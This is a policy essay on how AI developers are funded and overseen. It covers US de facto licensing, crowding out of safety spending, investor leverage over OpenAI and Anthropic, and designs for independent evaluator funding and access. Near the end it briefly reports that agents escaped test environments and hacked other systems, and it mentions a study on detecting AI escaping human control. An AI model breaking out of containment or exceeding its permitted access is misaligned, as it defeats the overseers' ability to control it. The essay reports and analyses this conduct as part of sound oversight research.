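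Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it was acting under pressure from the administration. OpenAI had good reason to take an informal request seriously, having just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Officially, the system is voluntary. A June executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it said it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president could not have created a compulsory permit system without relying on an existing law or getting Congress to pass a new one. But export control law already existed, so the government could ask for cooperation under the order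 and use export controls against a company that refused.

The Trump administration's framework for AI models amounts to licensing in practice, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In early November, officials were still refusing to release details, The Information reported.

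This pressure meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because the government can question a developer, judge its model and impose serious consequences. Bovens does not require the body that holds a developer to account to publish its criteria, so a developer could be accountable to the White House under secret rules.

What the developer is accountable *for* is much less clear. Without published criteria, a company cannot tell in advance which tests its model must pass, and the public cannot tell whether the government restricted a model because it was dangerous or because officials disliked its maker. The second possibility is plausible for Anthropic, since a federal judge found two months later that the same administration had punished the company for its speech. However, Lin's ruling did not concern the export controls, and worries about what hackers could do with Mythos 5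 may have been genuine. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the approval process "almost vibes-based" in comments quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed the administration for not hiring the experts it needed.

The government has some reason for secrecy. If it published exactly which hacking tests worried it, developers could train models to pass those tests, and foreign governments could learn what American agencies knew. But this does not justify keeping the whole procedure secret. When the FAA prepared to let the 737 MAX fly again, it published the changes it proposed to require and invited comments, then issued a final order explaining its decision. Airlines, pilots and the families of crash victims could see what Boeing had to fix and argue that the fixes were not enough.

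## AI developers whose safety work depends on outside money

The developers that governments struggle to replace also need a great deal of outside money. Some of it pays directly for safety research, but this adds little if the developer then cuts its own spending on that research. Far more comes from investors and suppliers, who usually want a return and may press for faster releases.

### When a gift replaces the developer's own spending

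Suppose a developer wants 100 units of safety work and would pay for all of it. If a donor supplies 30 units that are perfect substitutes, meaning the developer doesn't care who does them, the developer buys only the other 70 and the total is still 100. This is called crowding out. The donor has in effect given the developer the price of 30 units to spend on whatever it likes.

The result depends on what the donor offers:

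| Donor's offer | Developer buys | Donor supplies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 units the developer would have bought | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 30 units of work the developer would not have done | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| 30 percent of the cost of every unit | 91 | 39 | 130 |
| 120 units the developer would have partly bought | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The fourth row shows a matching grant, which makes each unit cheaper for the developer. The example assumes that the developer then wants 130 units instead of 100. In the last row, the gift is more than the developer wanted, so the total rises, but only by 20.

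Peter Warr (1983) and then Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, proved that if a government taxes people who already contribute to a public good and spends the money on the same good, they cut their contributions by the amount of the tax. This holds only if nobody's tax exceeds what they were giving and contributors care only about the total spent on the good.

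Outside funding tends to displace other contributions, but by less than a dollar for each dollar given. James Andreoni (1993) had students contribute to a shared fund, with and without a compulsory contribution, and found that each compulsory dollar displaced about 71 cents of voluntary giving. Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 US charities and found that government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents per dollar granted. Almost all of that drop occurred because the charities did less fundraising once they had the grant. A donor should therefore watch whether the recipient reduces its own effort, as well as what other donors do.

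Studies of research subsidies to companies have found different effects. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that grants from a US programme for small businesses displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell (2017) compared applicants ranked just above and below the cutoff for US Energy Department grants. She found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while larger grants at a later stage had no such benefit. Bronzini and Iachini (2014) found that subsidies in northern Italy raised investment at small firms but not at large ones.

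None of these studies concerns AI safety, but the Italian result fits the theory. A small firm may be unable to afford a good project that a large firm would probably fund anyway. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it is unlikely to leave a safety project undone for lack of money. A donor would add more by paying for work the developer has reasons to avoid, such as research that might delay a product.

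A donor can also ask for a board seat, not only research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years and received a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The partnership is a better reason for such a grant than the research alone, because a board seat can still matter even if another funder would have provided the money.

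### Help the developer can count on

The economist James Buchanan (1975) described a related problem, the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people who expect help make less effort to avoid needing it, even before they receive any money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could fix a flaw for 10. If it doesn't, a donor will pay outside researchers 15 to fix it, because the flaw would otherwise cause 50 in harm to the public. The developer expects this and leaves the flaw alone. Even if the donor announces in advance that it won't help, the developer has no reason to believe it, because paying 15 to prevent 50 in harm will still be worthwhile once the flaw exists.

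Farmers seem to respond to this kind of expectation. Deryugina and Kirwan (2018) found in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?* that US farmers who expected more government disaster aid bought less crop insurance, spent less on farming, and earned less from their crops.

A developer could similarly put less effort into finding ways around its safeguards if it expects a government institute to find them before release. Nobody has measured whether this happens. The incentive to cut back is weaker than in the example, because outsiders may miss a flaw and the developer will suffer if customers discover it. A donor could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to finish its own tests before outside help begins.

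### What the cloud companies got for their money

Gifts for safety research are tiny compared with the sums that developers raise from investors. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, is the most detailed official account of what early investors received. The staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the time the report was published, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

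The staff withheld many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership contained a particular term. All three companies obtained significant financial stakes, either as equity or as rights to revenue or profit. At least one partnership let the investor's executives consult with or advise the developer. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.

The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. One cloud company reasoned that this limited its risk because, if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the computers to someone else or use them itself.

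At least one agreement barred a developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud. The purpose was commercial, but such a term could also prevent a cautious developer from starting with a small release on its own service, where misuse may be easier to monitor.

Investors also got access to the developers' technology, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue the work itself. A developer might achieve less by slowing down for safety if its investor could continue without it.

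One cloud company saw its partner's revenue trends every week. It would quickly notice revenue lost to a delayed release, but it could not see an accident that the delay had prevented. However, the staff who reported this were studying competition, and their findings show what investors could do, not whether any investor pressed a developer to take more risk.

### What OpenAI's foundation can veto

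OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest a combined $110 billion, which would reduce the existing owners' percentage stakes.

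The foundation controls the company regardless of the size of its stake. It appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. Under OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can halt a model's release. Directors must also base safety and security decisions on OpenAI's mission, without weighing shareholders' profits.

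OpenAI's board had strong powers on paper in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. It reinstated him after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft influenced the outcome without a board vote by offering the staff jobs, which made them less dependent on OpenAI and gave them more power over the board.

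The foundation may also hesitate to use its veto. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that nearly every foundation director also sat on the company's board. A director might have to veto a plan they had already supported at the company. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a delay that hurt the company could also leave the foundation with less to give away.

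Fried thought that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Such a request would be a clear case of financial pressure on a safety rule, but OpenAI has not announced any plan to make one.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

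Under the original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a failsafe to protect investors. The required majority would increase over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, consider this a better design than OpenAI's. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and the withdrawal of state pension money followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice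 cream.

Trustees whom investors can remove have a reason to avoid fighting those investors. They may achieve more over the years than trustees who start a fight and lose. But they would also be most likely to back down when a safety measure was most expensive, which is when the public would most need them.

The trust was also slow to gain its full power. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites a 2024 TIME report that the trust would choose three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on April 14, 2026.

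Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Its new share structure protects the company from outside investors much more than from its own leaders. The seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and ordinary shareholders hold the rest (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). The trust still elects most of the board but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

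The founders have financial interests too. Dario Amodei's shares alone were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal motive to put profit first but does not remove it, and a founder may also want the charities to receive as much as possible.

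### Investors without votes

Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7 percent, but neither stake carries voting rights. Amazon could have owned 23.8 percent if it had converted all its notes into shares (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*). Google and six other suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm) agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

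Amazon and Google have other ways to influence Anthropic. They rent it computing power, resell its models and sell AI of their own (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Without casting a vote, a cloud company could hurt Anthropic by promoting a competitor's model more heavily.

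Anthropic has also promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the services. FTC figures from two years earlier show reported commitments of at least $3 billion to Google and $4 billion to Amazon. These fixed bills make it more expensive to stop selling a model that turns out to be unsafe.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic could afford a short pause, but a pause of several years could use up everything it has raised. Its cloud contracts come to around $450 billion over seven to ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that thezvi quotes. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $22.5 billion every six months. Anthropic could cover six months of payments from the money it held in June, even if it sold nothing, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more.

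The suppliers depend on Anthropic too. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. A supplier that damaged Anthropic would lose money on its Anthropic shares and might also lose a very large customer. The published terms do not show that Amazon or Google has asked Anthropic to weaken a safety measure.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

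The following May, Fortune reported, citing about six people, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

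That summer OpenAI told US senators that its promise of computing power had always applied to safety work across the company, not to a single team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, a narrower purpose than safety in general.

The wording of the promise matters because developers' computing power grows fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The promise would then cover 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company had 1,000 units in a later year, those 5 would be 0.5 percent of the total, while a promise of 20 percent of all its computing power would require 200. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

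OpenAI was raising money and selling a very popular product at the time, but this does not show that investors caused the shortage. Its leaders may have thought the team's research was unpromising, or they may have had too few chips for everyone. Leike's account is good evidence that safety research lost out to products, but much weaker evidence about who or what caused that choice.

### Anthropic's changing safety policy

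Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic also promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, so that it would not have to invent rules for a dangerous model after building it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete reported that the company had not fully kept a promise in its 2023 policy to define the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said the current policy defined which abilities would require the fourth level. The policy lacked detailed tests that would give early warning of those abilities.

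The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic had linked to a document showing the edits. Revising a policy is reasonable when researchers learn more about the risks. But Anthropic wrote the promise, decided when to change it and judged whether it had complied, so nobody outside the company could require it to keep the original terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change: it dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead. The new policy relied more on published risk reports and outside reviews, including reviews by METR.

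Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced a $30 billion investment round, and its dispute with the Pentagon was still going on. Neither fact shows why it changed the policy. Kaplan attributed the change to competition, which would affect even a developer funded entirely by donors. But investors' money allows developers to race each other at this speed, so it could have contributed to the change even if no investor asked for a weaker rule.

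On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his promise not to "bend to either business or political pressure". However, thezvi took the company's filing to mean that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Both could be true if Anthropic would delay an unsafe model but not slow its research in general. Investors and the public would then need to know how Anthropic decides that a model is unsafe, because the promise depends on that judgement.

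### When customers pay for safety

Commercial pressure can also make models safer, because a business that uses a faulty model may lose money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. In it, a provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency, not the provider, bears the cost.

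The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and then negotiates fees with each firm, and the firms decide how much more safety training to pay for. Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest because firms will pay more for a safer model. It shares this gain with the firms in the negotiation, so it may invest less than would be best for the whole industry.

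Each firm has a target level of safety and buys whatever the provider has not supplied:

firm's investment = target − provider's contribution

This is crowding out again. If the target is 100 and the provider contributes 30, the firm buys 70.

This example applies Tsoy's formulas to invented numbers. Eight firms each have a target of 10 and pay a flat subscription fee, and the provider gets half the gain from each negotiation. The provider must collect four times as much safety data to double its contribution, because its data is less relevant to each firm than the firm's own. Doubling a firm's safety level halves its avoidable accident costs. The provider's contribution includes 1 unit of safety that the model has before anyone invests.

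| Subsidy | Provider's contribution | Each firm's investment | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Halves the provider's costs | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Halves the firms' costs | 1 | 13.1 | 14.1 |

Subsidising the provider does not make the chatbots safer here, because each firm cuts its own investment by the same amount. It does reduce waste, since the provider collects 12 more units of data while the eight firms together buy 16 fewer. Subsidising the firms raises the safety level by about 41 percent, although the provider stops investing.

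A subsidy to the provider raises the safety level when firms buy no extra safety themselves, because there is no spending to crowd out. Tsoy's conclusion that subsidies increase safety investment therefore depends on who receives the subsidies. A government could also raise firms' safety targets, at no cost to itself, by fining them for accidents. But fines reduce profits and might discourage firms from using AI.

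Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that regulators enforce rules perfectly and that access to AI does not let one firm drive out the others. The model also covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency might pay extra for a chatbot that gives customers fewer wrong answers, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

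## Funding and access rules that protect oversight

Customers have little reason to pay for protection against catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people, so the money for checking those risks has to come from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay: insurers, funds run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries, levies on the whole industry, or a mix of these. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which would work best for frontier AI.

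Most of the safeguards below address only one kind of dependence, such as the need for money, and not others, such as the need for access.

### A levy on developers

Under a levy, every developer above a certain size pays into a common pool, and the pool pays the evaluators. The amount a developer owes doesn't depend on what any particular evaluator earns or on whether the developer likes a report.

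*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary funding pool, run by an independent nonprofit that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The main argument for making payment compulsory is that a company could leave a voluntary pool after a bad report.

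The rate needed to fund a given number of evaluators is:

levy rate = (number of evaluators × yearly cost of each) / developers' yearly revenue

If each evaluator costs $600,000 a year, including salary, computing power and overheads, 500 evaluators would cost $300 million a year. If the developers who owe the levy have a combined annual revenue of $150 billion, the levy would have to be 0.2 percent of revenue to cover that cost.

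| Evaluators | Yearly cost | Rate on $150 billion | Rate if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $120 million | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| 500 | $300 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | $600 million | 0.4% | 0.8% |

These rates are tiny compared with what developers spend on computing power. Staff would be harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to this work had only a few hundred full-time employees, so 500 funded evaluator posts might be hard to fill.

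A fixed rate also makes the fund's income rise and fall with the industry's. If revenue halved, a 0.2 percent levy would pay for only 250 evaluators, perhaps when struggling developers were most tempted to skimp on safety. The fund could keep a reserve, or the law could let the rate rise.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what to tax. A levy on revenue would raise almost nothing from a company that had built a dangerous model but not yet sold it. A levy on capital spending could miss developers that rent their computing power, because their cloud suppliers record much of that spending.

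The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for pooled payment, but it combined the pool with random assignment and repeat readings. Nobody has shown that a pool would have much effect by itself.

### Bargaining over renewal

A compulsory levy stops a single developer from punishing an evaluator, but developers as a group can still put pressure on the fund if the levy has an expiry date.

Suppose the levy of $300 million a year lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, and the government would replace only 20 percent of the money. Renewal is 95 percent likely if developers stay neutral and 65 percent likely if they campaign against it. Their opposition would therefore lower the fund's expected income by 0.3 × 0.8 × $300 million, or $72 million a year. The fund's managers would do better to accept any condition that harmed their work by less than that, such as a ten-day limit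 on tests, in return for the developers' neutrality.

The developers have a great deal of this power just before each renewal and little just after it, even though they must pay throughout. US drug companies had a similar opportunity each time Congress renewed their user fees.

A levy with no expiry date would shift the advantage away from developers, who would have to persuade the legislature to pass a new law to end it. Lawmakers often like expiry dates because they force a review of an agency that may be working badly. They could keep a scheduled review but let the levy continue unless they voted to stop it. They could also settle test deadlines separately, so that nobody could trade them for funding. The legislature could still repeal the levy after either change.

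### Choosing the evaluator

A pool does little good if developers can still pick the most lenient evaluator. In November 2026, four experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California license auditors and consider having officials assign them to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. At a state Senate hearing the month before, METR's Rif Saurous had described "soft pressure" on auditors to stay on good terms with developers in order to keep working with them.

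A developer might notify an agency that it was training a new model. The agency would rule out evaluators with conflicts of interest or without the right skills, and draw one at random from the rest. The evaluator might keep the assignment for several years before another replaced it. Koivula and Tlaie also want rotation, which they compare to British rules for auditors of listed companies.

Rotation has drawbacks. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) studied Italy, which required listed companies to change audit firms periodically, and found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. New AI evaluators would probably make similar mistakes from inexperience.

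Assignment would also fail if too few evaluators were qualified. If only two could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one had a conflict of interest, the draw could only select the other. An official could also abuse the system by sending the harshest evaluator to a company the governor disliked. Publishing the list of evaluators and the method of the draw would make this harder. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access, because otherwise the developer could refuse to let them in.

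### Payment by insurers

An insurer that must pay when a model causes harm wants an accurate account of the risk. It could hire the evaluator itself and charge the developer a lower premium if the results were good. Koivula and Tlaie cite a German precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations.

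Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, though two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which might gain from payment by insurers. Insurer payment suits harms that happen often enough for an insurer to learn which checks prevent them. It suits catastrophes much less, because insurance policies limit how much the insurer pays out. If an evaluation costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000, it saves the public $100 million on average. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the evaluation saves the insurer only $1 million on average, so the insurer won't buy it.

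A developer could also look for an insurer that asked fewer questions, just as bond issuers could choose the agency that would rate them more favorably. A developer needs little insurance unless courts would hold it responsible for the harm, so Koivula and Tlaie also want stronger liability laws.

### Public budgets and limits on income

A multi-year public budget makes it harder for politicians to cut an evaluator's funding soon after an unwelcome finding. The legislature would commit funds for, say, five years, and would have to vote again to take them back. Jones and Tarp found favourable results for stable governance aid, which gives this approach some indirect support.

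The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had even stronger protection. Congress let it draw money from the central bank, up to a cap, without yearly approval, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to draw the next instalment, and that July Congress cut the cap by almost half. Secure funding did not protect the bureau from its own leadership, so a public AI evaluator would also need a director whom politicians could not dismiss at will and a duty to publish its results. The main US testing centre has lacked both protections.

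Some monitoring can be done without developers' help but needs public or charitable money. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose looking for signs of AI systems escaping human control in public evidence, such as conversations that users share online. A developer could not stop this work by withdrawing access. They consider sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step to support it. They base this view on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, not a measured effect, and accept that much of the most useful evidence is private.

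An evaluator with several funders can limit how much it takes from each, so that it can more easily withstand losing one after a harsh report. Under EU law, an audit firm that receives more than 15 percent of its fees from one major client for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that client's audit committee.

Limiting each developer's share of an evaluator's income would achieve less in AI than in industries with more companies, because there are so few frontier developers. Six developers could each supply 15 percent of an evaluator's income and together supply 90 percent, and all six might prefer lenient evaluators. FAR.AI avoids this by capping the combined share from developers at 10 percent, but it can do so only because it has other funders.

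### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the Forum published its AEF-1 standard the same month. The standard's checklist covers matters such as access, control and conflicts of interest. One condition is that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

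AEF-1 can help readers compare evaluations, but it is voluntary, and evaluators fill in its checklist about their own work. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), one checklist item covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who have just left or are about to join. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the answer to this item was "No". METR's disclosures mention the talks, but someone who read only that answer would have missed them.

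Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which requires authors to consider interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also requires disclosure of a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar an evaluator that a competitor controls. Both gaps would be easy to close. The hope of future access is harder to address, because almost every evaluator has it and disclosing it would not remove it.

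The AI Evaluator Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, its open letter of September 18, 2026, which more than 200 people have now signed. The letter calls for embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Developers should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. Redactions should be limited in time and scope, and evaluators should be able to communicate promptly with a company's board. Each company should admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

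The signatories also ask for funding that would continue after unflattering findings, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They do not say who should provide the money. A compulsory pool could provide it, whereas a developer could break a promise to keep paying. Many signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from these terms, but the terms would also make it easier for outsiders to check their work.

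Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluation may achieve little if developers give the findings no weight in their decisions. Money and access cannot ensure that developers take the findings into account.

### Moving between evaluator and developer

Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move from a developer to an evaluator or the reverse. This makes it harder for a developer to reward an evaluator with a job, or to send an employee to judge their own former work.

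California has adopted a narrow cooling-off rule for audits of compliance with state law. Under Assembly Bill 1405, an audit firm may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The bill also bans audits by anyone with an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. This could cover a pending job offer, but the agency would have to find out about it.

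Barring a former OpenAI employee from evaluating OpenAI for a year does little harm, because that person can evaluate Google in the meantime. Banning evaluators from later working for developers does much more harm, because some good researchers might then refuse to become evaluators. A sensible compromise would be to ban evaluators from discussing jobs with a developer while they are evaluating it and for a few months afterwards.

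### Checking the evaluators

An evaluator could still do poor work with all these safeguards in place. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies.

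Some evidence suggests that such inspections work. Several countries blocked the board from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the US. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not. The two groups worked in different countries, which may explain part of the difference.

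Companies can also compromise an overseer by hiring its staff. The accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

An equivalent body for AI could rerun a sample of tests and read the evaluators' notes. It could check whether an evaluator had looked at enough evidence to support a low estimate of catastrophic risk, though it could not prove the estimate right. It could also compare early drafts with the published report, which would provide some of the missing evidence on whether evaluators soften their findings.

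### Access by agreement and by law

The European Commission has the strongest legal right of access. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model through an API or to its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. If a provider breaks the rules or refuses access for an evaluation, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

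The Commission has only begun to use these powers. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month.

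Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU's legal access would be weakest during development, when embedded evaluators hope to find the most serious problems.

The EU's rule on external evaluators is in a separate Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer searches for an evaluator and cannot find one. The shortage of experts could therefore excuse a developer from outside review. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

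Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They propose a common way of describing levels of access, which would help a regulator notice if an evaluator had received much less access than it needed. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

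Access by agreement can go deeper than this. METR's staff at Anthropic can talk to employees informally, which a regulator is unlikely to achieve with a written demand. But Anthropic can let the agreement expire. A law could require a minimum level of access that continues even if the developer and evaluator fall out, and leave developers free to offer more. Some developers might then offer only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do as little as they can when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement.

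### What California and New York require

Neither California nor New York currently requires a frontier developer to submit to outside review. The two laws California passed in September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire them, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

| Law | Main duties | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
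| California SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | They must disclose their use of outside evaluators but need not use any |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for "independent verification organizations" | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register and meet independence rules | Voluntary, but only registered auditors may do covered audits from 2029 |
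| New York RAISE Act | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, from 2027 | Not required |

Verification organisations under SB 813 must report each year on their standards and on funding that might affect their independence. Auditors under AB 1405 must keep their records for at least ten years, so that an investigator could check how they reached a conclusion. The state must complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

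SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for audits, because having had one is relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from a model. This may increase demand for audits, but a developer seeking protection in court would prefer a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

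Governor Gavin Newsom's experts recommend going much further, with compulsory independent testing against state standards throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

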